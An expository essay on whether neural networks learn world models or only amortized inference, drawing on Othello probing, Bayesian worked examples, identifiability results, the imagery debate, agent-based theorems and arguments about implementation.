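# Does a neural network have a world model, or has it only learned to infer? Whether the distinction is well defined

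## What are a world model, inference and amortized inference?

In research on neural networks, a world model is a part of a system that represents the state of some domain, the rules by which that state changes, or both. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik imagined an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of outside reality in its head and tries out actions on it first. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, AI researchers took up the idea in the 1960s, dropped it in the 1980s and have now returned to it, but still don't agree on the details. Some researchers think that existing networks have formed world models during training, while others think that these networks have only learned to get quickly from evidence to conclusions.

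In 2022, researchers trained a network to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello from transcripts, which list the squares in the order the players used them. Nobody showed the network a board or told it the rules, yet after training its predictions were nearly always legal. The researchers then trained probes on the network. A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that takes the network's activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs) and predicts some chosen variable, in this case what is on each square. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, reports about 98% accuracy for one of their probes.

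On the *model reading* of this result, the network has a component that represents how the game works, which it uses to compute its answers. It keeps something like a board, updates it by something like the rules, and finds the squares where a move is legal. On the *inference reading*, the network has learned a mapping from lists of moves to conclusions, and no separate component represents the rules.

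Both interpretations are compatible with the probe's success. If a mapping is good at working out which squares are occupied, a probe can read those squares from its activations. So decoding the board can't settle the dispute, and we need some terms from statistics to explain what the dispute is about.

### Hidden causes and inference

Suppose a dog barks in the hall. On an ordinary evening, somebody is at the door with probability 0.1. The dog barks with probability 0.9 when somebody is there and 0.2 when nobody is.

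Those three numbers make up a generative model, which is a probability distribution over hidden causes and the observations they produce. Anyone who has them can run the model forwards to simulate as many evenings as they like. The bark is the observation, and the visitor is a latent variable, meaning a quantity in the model that the person indoors does not observe directly.

Inference goes backwards, from the bark to the visitor. The result is the posterior, the probability of the hidden cause once the evidence is in, and Bayes's rule gives it:

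$$P(\text{visitor} \mid \text{bark}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.09}{0.27} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Keeping the three numbers separate is useful when one of them changes. If visitors are at the door half the time on Saturdays, one can replace the 0.1 with 0.5, keep the facts about the dog the same, and get 0.82 without ever having heard the dog bark on a Saturday.

Calculating the posterior exactly can take too much computation. The sum in the denominator has two terms here because there is one yes-or-no cause, but with thirty such causes it has about a billion. Statisticians therefore approximate the posterior. Monte Carlo methods draw many guesses at the hidden causes and weight them by how well they fit the data. Variational methods choose a convenient family of distributions and adjust the parameters step by step to find a member close to the posterior.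 Mnih and Gregor (2014), in *Neural Variational Inference and Learning*, point out that both are iterative procedures that run for each data point. The work done for one data point is not reused for the next.

### Learning the answers in advance

Amortized inference gets around this by doing a lot of computation beforehand to learn a mapping from observations to posteriors, so that each new case needs only a single quick evaluation. The term comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. The usual method, which Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant describe in *Bayesian models and neural networks*, is to collect many pairs of an observation and its posterior, and train a neural network to produce the posterior from the observation. Such a network is called a recognition network or inference network.

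Sometimes the mapping can be exact. Griffiths and his co-authors work through a case in which a simple Bayesian classifier and a one-layer neural network turn out to be the same function. The dog makes a small version of it. Let $x$ be 1 if the dog barks and 0 if it doesn't, and let the network's output be

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 x)}}$$

With $w_0 = -4.28$ and $w_1 = 3.58$, the network outputs one third after a bark and about 0.014 after silence. Bayes's rule gives the same probabilities, so the network is doing perfect inference.

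Neither of the two weights stores the chance of a visitor separately. Suppose a second household has visitors twice as often (0.2) and a more excitable dog, which barks at 97% of visitors and 49% of the time when there is no visitor. The weights for this household are the same, up to rounding, so somebody who inspected the network could not tell which household it came from. They also could not adjust it for a Saturday when the chance of a visitor is one half, because the correct probability of a visitor after a bark would then be 0.82 in the first household and 0.67 in the second.

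Griffiths and colleagues describe the contrast as one between generative models, which start with how causes produce observations, and discriminative models, which directly learn to infer causes from observations. They add that the two can treat the same data differently, especially when some of it is missing.

The models that made recognition networks well known had explicit generative models. *The Helmholtz Machine* (Dayan, Hinton and colleagues, 1995) paired a generative network, which ran from hidden causes to data, with a recognition network, which ran from data to an estimate of the causes. The machine is named after Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist who thought of perception as unconscious inference. The variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2014), has the same two parts. Its encoder takes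 an observation and outputs the parameters of a distribution over the latent variables, and its decoder turns a sample from that distribution back into data. Both parts are trained together.

An engineer can identify the decoder as the model, and can delete it without affecting how well the encoder infers. The game-playing network wasn't built as a separate encoder and decoder, so its design doesn't identify any part as the model.

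"Amortized inference" also has a second, looser use in cognitive science. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used the term for algorithms that do computation in advance so that they can answer a wide range of later questions quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, asked whether people do something similar. They meant storing the answer to one question and reusing it as a step in answering another, with no recognition network involved. They were challenging the assumption that the mind runs a "memoryless" algorithm, one that repeats the full computation even when the same question comes up twice.

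Gershman and Goodman gave 146 people a chart of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5, and every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior has defected and 0.3 if his superior is loyal. The easier of two questions was about a middle-ranking officer, given what his two subordinates had done. The harder one was about the general, and answering it included answering the easier one as a step. Half of the participants answered the easier question first. Gershman and Goodman applied Bayes's rule to each person's answer to the easier question to predict that person's answer to the harder one. The prediction correlated with the real answer at 0.28 when the easier question came first, but not significantly (−0.11) when it came second. In a second experiment, people answered the harder question faster, relative to a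 matched control question, if they had already answered the easier one.

A correlation of 0.28 is weak, and people surely did other things besides reuse their answers. But the control supports reuse, because the matched question shared no step with the others and the correlation was absent there in both orders. The participants had the generative model in front of them, as a chart with numbers on it, and some still reused their answers, so having a model is compatible with amortizing inferences.

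### What a single mapping costs

A recognition network has one set of weights for every case it will ever meet, and it pays for this in accuracy. Griffiths and colleagues separate two kinds of error. The first is approximation error: the convenient family of distributions may not contain the true posterior, so even its best member is somewhat off. The second they call amortization error, the further loss because the network does not output that best member. Machine-learning researchers usually speak of the amortization gap. For an observation $x$ with true posterior $p(z \mid x)$ over the latent variables $z$, and a network that outputs $\tilde{q}_x$, one can write it as

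$$\text{gap}(x) = D_{KL}\big(\tilde{q}_x \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big) - \min_{q}\, D_{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big)$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far one distribution is from another (it is zero when they coincide) and the minimum runs over the whole family. The second term is what a patient procedure could reach by working on this one $x$ alone.

In the dog example, a recognition network could receive the day of the week as well as the bark but be too small to use the day. It would then have to give every bark the same answer. With six ordinary evenings to each Saturday, the best such answer is about 0.46. The right answers are 0.33 on ordinary evenings and 0.82 on Saturdays, so the network's error is larger on Saturdays.

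This unevenness is general, because training minimizes the average error over the cases that come up, so common cases get most of the network's capacity. Griffiths and colleagues describe a simulation by Dasgupta and co-workers in which a recognition network with only two hidden units learned to solve small problems in probability. It did much better on problems whose answers resembled those in its training. People similarly do better on Bayesian problems with believable numbers. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that this refutes the view that the brain is a general-purpose inference engine.

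Worse performance on unfamiliar cases is evidence against an inference engine that works equally well on everything. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that people have a world model and run hurried inference on it, since hurried inference could also be less accurate on unfamiliar cases. Accuracy on familiar cases, in turn, is poor evidence that a network uses a world model, because a large enough network can shrink its amortization gap to almost nothing on the cases it trained on.

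### Where the work gets done

There are at least three ways to arrange a system that answers questions about some domain.

One way to answer questions is to have a rich model and do almost no inference. To find out where Mars will be next March, you can run a detailed simulation of the solar system up to that date. Nearly all the knowledge and computation are in the model, and the only inference left is reading off the planet's position.

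The model can also be simple and the inference elaborate. A street map lists which junctions connect to which but contains no routes. A search program has to find the route when somebody asks for it, which can take a lot of computation on a big map. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page, but people have spent centuries working out what follows from them.

The remaining option is a learned mapping with no separately stored model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, includes navigation among its test domains. The network it tests there produces directions between points in Manhattan, as Quanta Magazine explains. Nobody installed a map in the network or attached a search program, but something like a map might have formed inside it during training, and Vafa and his colleagues wanted to find out whether one had.

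The model reading fits both the simulation and the street map, because each has a component that represents how the domain works and that one could in principle remove, change and put back. Someone who defends the model reading of a particular network still has to say which arrangement they mean, because a detailed simulator would be quite different internally from a page of rules plus a search. On the inference reading, the entire network is a learned mapping.

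Many systems combine a world model with learned inference. A chess program, for example, may use the explicit rules to look several moves ahead and then score each position with a trained network that has no rules in it. The search uses a world model, and the scoring is learned inference. So it is usually better to ask about a particular computation than about the network as a whole.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, has a notation that shows where the seam would be. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write a world model as a distribution

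$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

which takes the current state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$ and predicts the next state, the next observation and the reward. When the system can't see the whole state, it also needs an encoder, $q_\theta(s_t \mid h_t)$, that estimates the state from the history $h_t$ of observations and actions so far. The encoder is a recognition network in all but name.

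In the board game, the encoder maps the list of moves to the board, and the dynamics map a board and a move to the next board. An encoder alone would be enough to produce the board that the probe finds. A network could work out the position after move twenty directly from the twenty moves, without applying a rule to the position after move nineteen. The two readings differ on whether anything inside the network plays the part of $p_\theta$.

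### Three senses of "world model"

Some of the quarrel is only about words, because people use "world model" for three different things.

The weakest sense of "world model" is a representation of the current state, such as which squares on an Othello board hold black discs and which hold white. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses this sense and leaves the effects of actions to later work. A stronger sense is a rule for how states change, such as which discs flip when black plays in the corner. Zidan and colleagues report that specialists in model-based reinforcement learning often mean a learned rule of this kind, called a transition function, together with a predictor of rewards. The strongest sense is a simulator that can run on hypothetical cases. It could show how the game would stand if black had played elsewhere five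 moves ago, or which moves would be legal if discs flipped only along diagonals.

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, drew similar distinctions in his 2024 essay *Language Models, World Models, and Human Model-Building*, which Mitchell summarizes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Andreas orders models by the questions they can answer, using the solar system as his example. A look-up table is the simplest, a fixed list of questions with memorized answers. A map comes next, and shows which planet is closest to the Sun but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with planets on moving arms, can show Mercury's position tomorrow. It can't show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier, because it moves the planets with gears and doesn't model forces. Answering that question requires a simulator that includes gravity.

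Andreas also insists on asking how much work the user of a model has to do. To get an answer from a map of the solar system, someone has to look at it and compare distances. This work is inference in the sense above, and the same model can require a lot of it or a little. A model inside a network has no outside user, so some other part of the network must do the inference. Mitchell says that what plays this role, in brains as well as machines, is still poorly understood.

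On the same scale, she thinks the geometric arrangement of words inside language models is like a map, and their ability to keep track of who is doing what in a story is perhaps like an orrery. She knows of little evidence for anything like a detailed causal simulator. A person can accept all of that and still say that language models do or don't have world models, depending on which sense of the term they mean.

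### Probes and interventions

One of the two main tools researchers use to look inside a network is a probe, which shows whether a variable can be read from the activations. Andreas (2024) explains in the lecture *Language Models as World Models* that a probe has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the state of the world by itself, and its success would then be no evidence about the network.

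Andreas and his co-workers had tried linear probes on language models that read instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. The probes recovered the full state of a beaker about 75% of the time, compared with 63% for assuming that no beaker ever changes. On text adventure games, the probes' figure was 95% or more. Andreas thinks these representations are probably a collection of the most recent information in the text about each object, along with what follows from it. But he adds that they are structured and that they affect what the network does.

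Establishing that last point requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing an activation or a weight and observing the output. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Radford and co-workers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was favourable. The network generated negative reviews when the researchers held that unit at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. A probe alone could have picked up a number that the rest of the network doesn't use. The intervention rules this out, but it doesn't decide between the two readings, because a learned mapping also has intermediate results, and changing one of them will change the output.

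## Why can one behaviour be explained by different models?

Suppose a network receives one binary observation $x$ and outputs the correct probability that a hidden cause $z$ is present, which is 0.8 when $x=1$ and 0.2 when $x=0$. Infinitely many generative models make these outputs correct, so we cannot identify a single model from the outputs alone.

### The same conclusions from different models

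Bayes's rule gives the network's outputs from at least two different models. The obvious one has a prior of $P(z=1)=0.5$, with $P(x=1 \mid z=1)=0.8$ and $P(x=1 \mid z=0)=0.2$. Another has a prior of $P(z=1)=0.32$, with $P(x=1 \mid z=1)=0.5$ and $P(x=1 \mid z=0)\approx 0.059$. In the first model, the cause is present half the time and usually produces $x=1$. In the second, the cause is rarer and produces $x=1$ only half the time, but $x=1$ hardly ever occurs without it.

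To find the whole family, write $m$ for $P(x=1)$, which the network never outputs. The prior is the average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each observation occurs:

$$P(z=1) = 0.8m + 0.2(1-m) = 0.2 + 0.6m$$

The other two numbers follow from Bayes's rule turned round:

$$P(x=1 \mid z=1) = \frac{0.8m}{0.2+0.6m}, \qquad P(x=1 \mid z=0) = \frac{0.2m}{0.8-0.6m}$$

Setting $m=0.5$ gives the first model and $m=0.2$ gives the second. With $m=0.8$, the prior is 0.68 and the other two numbers are 0.94 and 0.5. Any $m$ strictly between 0 and 1 works, so the prior can take any value strictly between 0.2 and 0.8. A model of this kind has three numbers, and the network fixes two of them. The two households with dogs belong to another such family.

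Models that produce the same behaviour can differ in more ways when there are more possible observations. If $x$ could take a thousand values, a network with the correct posterior for each would leave 999 numbers undetermined, because the same posteriors are compatible with any distribution over $x$.

Anyone who has the training data can find $m$ by counting how often $x=1$, and the rest of the model follows. But $m$ then comes from the data, and the network didn't need it to give correct answers. It would matter only if the prior changed, as it did on Saturdays in the dog example.

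### The same observations from different hidden causes

A network that predicts sequences, like the one trained on Othello transcripts, determines a probability distribution over observations. The probability it gives a whole transcript is the product of its probability for the first move, its probability for the second move given the first, and so on. But this distribution leaves open which hidden causes produced the observations.

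Suppose we know only that $x$ equals 1 half the time. The model with prior 0.5 and likelihoods 0.8 and 0.2 fits, because $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. So does a model with prior 0.25 and likelihoods 0.8 and 0.4, because $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. But after $x=1$ is observed, the probability of the hidden cause is 0.8 in the first model and 0.4 in the second. A fair coin with no hidden cause would fit too, and no amount of data on $x$ can distinguish the three.

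Assuming extra structure can sometimes narrow the possible models to one. For example, we might assume that one hidden binary cause produces three binary signals, which are independent of each other given the cause. With that independence assumed, the frequencies of the eight possible patterns generally identify the model, except for which value of the cause is called 1. The model has seven parameters, and the eight frequencies supply seven independent numbers because they must sum to one.

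In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved that observations do not identify continuous hidden variables, even if these are statistically independent, when any nonlinear function may connect them to the observations. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, explain how to construct alternative hidden variables. One transforms the true hidden variables into independent standard Gaussian variables, rotates these, and then undoes the first transformation. Rotation leaves the distribution of independent standard Gaussians unchanged, so the new hidden variables have exactly the same distribution as the old ones. They also generate exactly the same data if the function that produces the observations is changed to match.

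For example, suppose a picture of a ball depends on the ball's height $h$ and brightness $b$, rescaled to be independent standard Gaussians. Then $(h+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(h-b)/\sqrt{2}$ are independent standard Gaussians as well. A model with these two mixtures as its hidden variables can produce the same pictures with the same frequencies as a model with $h$ and $b$. People would say that the real variables are height and brightness, but the pictures are equally good evidence for the mixtures.

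### Can a preference for simplicity pick out the right causes?

Zhang and colleagues point out that different functions can fit the data equally well, and that neural networks tend to learn simple ones. They ask whether this bias towards simplicity is enough to recover the true hidden variables. They define learning a world model as recovering these variables up to some simple transformation. Their result is therefore about representing a state, and doesn't cover rules for how states change.

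A network can solve a prediction task with a *flat* solution, which goes straight from the observation to the answer, or a *hierarchical* solution, which first computes the hidden variables and then gets the answer from them. Neither solution makes errors on the training data. The difference between them resembles the dispute between the inference reading and the model reading.

To compare the complexity of different solutions, Zhang and colleagues treat every variable as a string of bits, each 1 or −1. Any function of these bits equals a weighted sum of products of the bits, and its degree is the number of bits in the longest product. Copying one bit has degree 1. Multiplying five bits together, which shows whether an odd or even number of them are −1, has degree 5. A solution's complexity is the total degree of its parts.

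For a single task, the flat solution never has a higher total degree than the hierarchical one, so this bias does not favour computing the hidden variables. With many tasks, a network can compute the hidden variables once and reuse them. Computing $d$ hidden variables adds at most $d^2$ to the total degree, so the hierarchical solution has the lower total once the reductions on the separate tasks add up to more than that. With ten hidden variables and a reduction of two degrees per task, 51 tasks would be enough.

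Having many tasks doesn't guarantee that the network computes the right variables, though. If the tasks are a uniform random sample of all possible functions, every invertible scrambling of the hidden variables is equally simple on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that tasks of low degree in the true variables appear somewhat more often than in a uniform sample. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest solution then recovers the true variables, though it may reorder them or flip their signs.

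This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The function that produces the observation from the hidden variables must be invertible, so the observation has to determine those variables completely. A bark doesn't determine whether there is a visitor, so the theorem doesn't cover the dog example or any other case where the evidence leaves some uncertainty. Training must also find the simplest solution overall, using a representation with the same number of bits as the true variables. Finally, some tasks must have a single hidden variable as their answer, although Zhang and colleagues note that such tasks can be extremely rare and conjecture that the theorem often doesn't need them.

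The architecture matters too. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a network's building blocks don't suit the tasks, the simplest solution can still scramble the variables. In a small experiment, they trained transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to predict the motion of thrown and colliding objects. Replacing some of the standard units with linear and quadratic ones lowered the error on unfamiliar speeds and sizes, though both versions had almost no error in training. The two networks had therefore learned different functions, but this couldn't be seen from their performance on the training data. The lower error isn't direct evidence, however, that the better network had recovered the true variables.

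The result seems to depend mostly on the assumption about tasks. Assuming that tasks are simple in terms of height and brightness already favours those variables over their mixtures. If tasks were instead simple in terms of the mixtures, the same theorem would recover the mixtures. The tasks people give to networks may well be simple in terms of the things people have words for. But then the tasks identify the variables, and someone who had only the observations still could not identify them.

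### The same answers from different representations

Even if everybody agreed on the hidden variables, they could still disagree about how a system represents them. Herbert Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* gives the example of a geometry question about whether two lines cross. One system could store axioms and prove a theorem. Another could store the coordinates of points on the lines and solve a pair of equations, and a third could make a drawing and scan it for a crossing. All three would give the same answer.

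Psychologists in the 1970s had a long argument of this kind about mental imagery. Some thought that people imagine a scene using a representation like a picture, while others thought the representation was more like a set of abstract statements, or propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could never settle the matter, because experiments can only test a representation together with the processes that use it.

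His proof divides a theory of the mind into an encoding $E$, which turns a stimulus $S$ into an internal representation, a transformation $T$, which turns one representation into another, and a decoding $D$, which turns a representation into a response. Now take a rival theory with a different kind of representation. Suppose there is a one-to-one function $f$ that translates the first kind into the second, and that one can compute both $f$ and its inverse. The rival theory can then use the processes

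$$E^* = f \circ E, \qquad T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D \circ f^{-1}$$

When it runs them in order, each translation cancels against the next one, and

$$D^*(T^*(E^*(S))) = D(T(E(S)))$$

The rival theory predicts the same response as the original to every stimulus. It can also predict the same reaction times, if each of its steps takes as long as the corresponding step of the original.

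Anderson described how two different theories could explain an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which people had to say whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. In a picture theory, the mind can represent the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, turn the grid upright in small steps, and compare it with a stored grid. In a propositional theory, the mind can list the letter's line segments, with their lengths and their angles to an axis, and change the angle in equally small steps. Anderson argued that the small steps are as arbitrary in the picture theory as in the propositional one, since a computer can turn a grid by 180 degrees as easily as by 10.

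Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accused Anderson of five fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. Anderson's proof fails without such a function, and Anderson had made it a condition that the rival representation preserve every distinction the original makes. For example, a grid of brightness values can't be recovered from the sentence "the cup is left of the plate", because many grids fit the sentence. Hayes-Roth concluded that differences in representation can affect performance qualitatively. That is right when one representation loses information that the other keeps, but it doesn't help distinguish a pair like the two letter theories, where the translation exists.

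Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued for propositions in the imagery debate, published another critique in 1979. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he thought the main evidence for choosing between computational theories in general was relative complexity, meaning how a task's difficulty varies from case to case. Anderson's proof allows for this by speeding up the rival theory's steps until the times agree. Anderson conceded that enough knowledge of the brain's physiology could rule out such adjustments, but thought nobody had it. He answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

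Engineers do have that knowledge for an artificial network, because they know exactly which operations a layer can perform. A theory that needs laborious translations at every step may therefore require more computation than the network can perform. Engineers can also examine the network's internal workings.

Anderson's argument also gives only limited support to scepticism about world models, because the rival theory has a counterpart for each internal state of the original and for each step between them. If the original updates a board move by move, so does the rival, in a different notation. Anderson considered the distinction between two such theories almost meaningless. Even if he is right about pictures and propositions, it can still matter whether a network has a state and an update rule at all. A direct mapping from move lists to legal moves has no counterpart for the intermediate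 boards, so it isn't one of Anderson's translations. Behaviour still can't rule it out, because it would produce the same outputs.

### What behaviour does fix

Behaviour still determines which histories a model must distinguish to predict a process as well as possible. Suppose a lamp flashes with probability one half each second, except that it never flashes twice in a row. After any history that ends with a flash, the lamp stays dark for the next second. After any other history, the chance of a flash is one half. For prediction, every history therefore belongs to one of two classes. A machine that remembers the last ten seconds can predict equally well, but it distinguishes histories that lead to the same predictions. Merging those histories leaves the same two classes.

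In 2001 Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved that, in general, a process has only one set of minimal predictive states, apart from the states' names. Two histories belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. These states contain all the information that the past has about the future, and no coarser grouping of histories does. Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh published a related idea in the same year for systems that act. Their predictive state representations describe a state by the probabilities of various tests, such as "if I push the door, will it open?" Different sets of tests can be used, but the resulting descriptions can be converted into one another.

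Minimal predictive states can leave out much of what people want a world model to include. Suppose that either of the two models in which $x=1$ half the time generates a new hidden cause and a new observation every evening, independently of all earlier evenings. Past evenings then don't help predict the next one, so there is only one predictive state, and it doesn't record the hidden cause. Similarly, no moves remain in Othello once the board is full, so all full boards share a predictive state whatever the colours of the discs.

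A transformer can predict perfectly without having the current predictive state in its activations, because it has access to the entire transcript at each step. It needs only enough information for the next prediction, and can go back to the earlier moves for the one after that. A recurrent network does need the state in its activations, because they are all it carries forward from the past.

### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

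Actions can reveal more than predictions of a single variable can. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that one can view even a policy, the function that selects an agent's actions, as implicitly containing a model of the world. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition function $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, so their result concerns the rules by which states change.

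The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

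Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot whose goal is either to repair a machine or to find an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice is evidence about which option is more likely to work. To measure a transition probability, they have the agent choose between two goals. Both require it to take action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n$ times, returning to $s$ between attempts. Under one goal, the agent succeeds if the outcome is $s'$ at most $r$ times; under the other, it succeeds if the outcome is $s'$ more than $r$ times. The researcher presents this choice for each value of $r$ and notes the value at which the agent switches goals.

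Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and $n$ is 100. The median number of successes is 30, so an optimal agent picks "more than $r$" for every $r$ up to 29, and "at most $r$" from 30 onwards. Dividing the switching point by the number of trials gives 0.3. A less than optimal agent may switch in the wrong place, but only within limits. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat{p}$ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

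$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the error in this example is at most about 0.07, and for $n = 10{,}000$ it is at most about 0.007. But for a rare transition with a true probability of 0.001, the permitted error at $n = 100$ is nearly five times that probability, so the agent could be competent without having learned the transition at all.

The guarantee does not hold for agents that only pursue immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can have a policy from which we can learn nothing about the transition probabilities. This is because the agent only has to choose the best action for the next step, which it can do without information about how likely the action is to work.

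They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The average error still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents became competent at longer goals. This result is encouraging because no real agent is good at everything, but the environment was tiny and fully visible. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) also considers agents that are good at only some goals, and examines whether a transition can be recovered from an agent that does well on the goals that depend on it.

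The policy fixes a model here because the agent handles a large number of goals, and the right choices for them depend on the transition probabilities in different ways. The network with outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 handles only two cases, which left a whole family of models open. The agent is also assumed to see the whole state, which rules out hidden causes. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables if it couldn't see the whole state. Some ambiguity remains even in their setting, because the transition function doesn't show which of two variables influences the other within a single time step.

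### A model in the agent, or one implied by its behaviour?

One could object to the theorem that a clever enough observer can find a model in anything, and some other results do deserve this objection. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, for instance, shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it had beliefs and maximized expected utility. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that picks actions at random, which needs no world model. They make a similar complaint about the "good regulator" theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. They say it shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, which is true even of a policy that takes the same action in every state.

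The procedure for recovering transition probabilities is the same for every agent and environment in the theorem's scope, and its only input is the policy. The procedure itself contains no information about those probabilities, so if it returns accurate ones, they must have come from the agent. A trained probe doesn't offer the same assurance, because it may compute part of the answer itself.

But information in the policy could take almost any form inside the agent. The agent could be an enormous look-up table that lists the right action for every history and every goal. Such an agent would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and the procedure would extract an excellent transition model from it. For the transition with probability 0.3, the table contains thirty entries for "more than $r$" followed by entries for "at most $r$", and the researcher turns them into a probability by counting. Richens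 and colleagues accept this limit. They write that the theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one, for planning or anything else.

No one could build such a table for a realistic environment, and limited space may force an agent to store each transition probability once and reuse it for many goals. This is plausible, and it resembles Zhang and colleagues' finding that a shared representation is more efficient when there are many tasks. But it relies on the extra assumption that the agent's space is limited, which the theorem does not make.

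The table and an agent with a stored transition model would also respond differently to being edited, even if they had behaved identically until then. Changing the model's stored 0.3 to 0.6 would shift the agent's choices for every goal that depended on that transition, whereas changing one entry in the table would alter only one choice.

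## Does looking inside the network settle which model it has?

Philosophers of language proposed a test much like this edit for human speakers, in response to a doubt that W. V. Quine raised in 1970. Two different grammars can allow exactly the same sentences, and a speaker who has never heard of either behaves in a way that fits both. Quine asked what could make one grammar, rather than the other, the one that the speaker unconsciously follows. Anderson's argument about mental images raises the same problem for representations.

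### Rules and lists

In 1981 Gareth Evans replied to Quine by describing an artificial language of ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. The name "a" refers to John and the predicate "F" means bald, so "Fa" means that John is bald. One theory of this language has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has twenty-one axioms, twenty for the individual words and one for combining a name with a predicate. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories.

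Evans thought that a speaker could still have tacit knowledge of the second theory and not the first. For each word, the speaker would need a single internal state that causes all their reactions to the ten sentences containing it. Martin Davies generalized this in 1987. He argued that wherever a theory derives several meanings from one axiom, a single state should cause the corresponding abilities. The evidence for such a state is that the speaker gains and loses those abilities together.

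Suppose that two networks translate this language into English. The first has a component for each word and another that combines them, while the second has a separate entry for each sentence. Destroying the first network's component for "a" leaves it unable to translate the ten sentences about John, but doesn't affect the other ninety. Destroying an entry in the second network removes only one translation. If both networks are taught to translate "Fk", where "k" is a new name for Mary, the first can also translate the nine other sentences with "k", while the second learns only "Fk". By Evans's and Davies's criterion, the first network has the rule and the second has a list, although their translations were identical before the damage and the new lesson.

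Damage alone can be misleading, though. A third network might keep its hundred entries in ten groups, one for each name. Its sentences about John would be stored together but would not share a rule. If the group for "a" were destroyed, this network would lose the same ten sentences as the first network, but it would have to learn every new sentence separately.

The criterion also assumes that we can tell which part of a network is the state for "a". In trained networks, one unit often takes part in many unrelated computations, and a single piece of information can be spread across many units. So someone has to decide which patterns of activation to treat as one state. If there are no limits on that decision, almost anything would count as having almost any structure.

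### Does a rock run every program?

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. If he was right, the claim that a network implements a certain algorithm gives us no information about it.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) illustrates the argument with a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Suppose we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from outside keeps altering it slightly, so Putnam assumes that it is never in the same total physical state twice. We can call its states during the first minute $s_1$, those during the second minute $s_2$, and so on up to $s_7$. Let A mean "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" and let B mean "$s_2$ or $s_4$ or $s_6$". The rock goes through ABABABA, just as the machine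 does, and the same method works for any other machine without inputs.

Chalmers replied that the rock matches only one run of the machine. To implement the machine, a system must move from state A to state B however it got into state A. The rock fails this test because slightly different surroundings would have sent it into a different state. It also has nothing corresponding to the transitions the machine could have made but didn't make on that run.

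Chalmers himself showed that this demand for counterfactuals is weaker than it looks. Suppose the rock contains a clock (a part that reliably steps through a sequence) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). We can then label the combinations of clock and dial positions so that the rock satisfies all the counterfactuals for any machine without inputs.

Machines with inputs are harder to imitate, but a record of all past inputs is enough. For example, suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. The first machine meets the definition for the second if we add a dial and a record of inputs, and label each possible record with the state the prime-testing machine would have reached after those inputs. Whoever writes the labels has to do the prime-testing.

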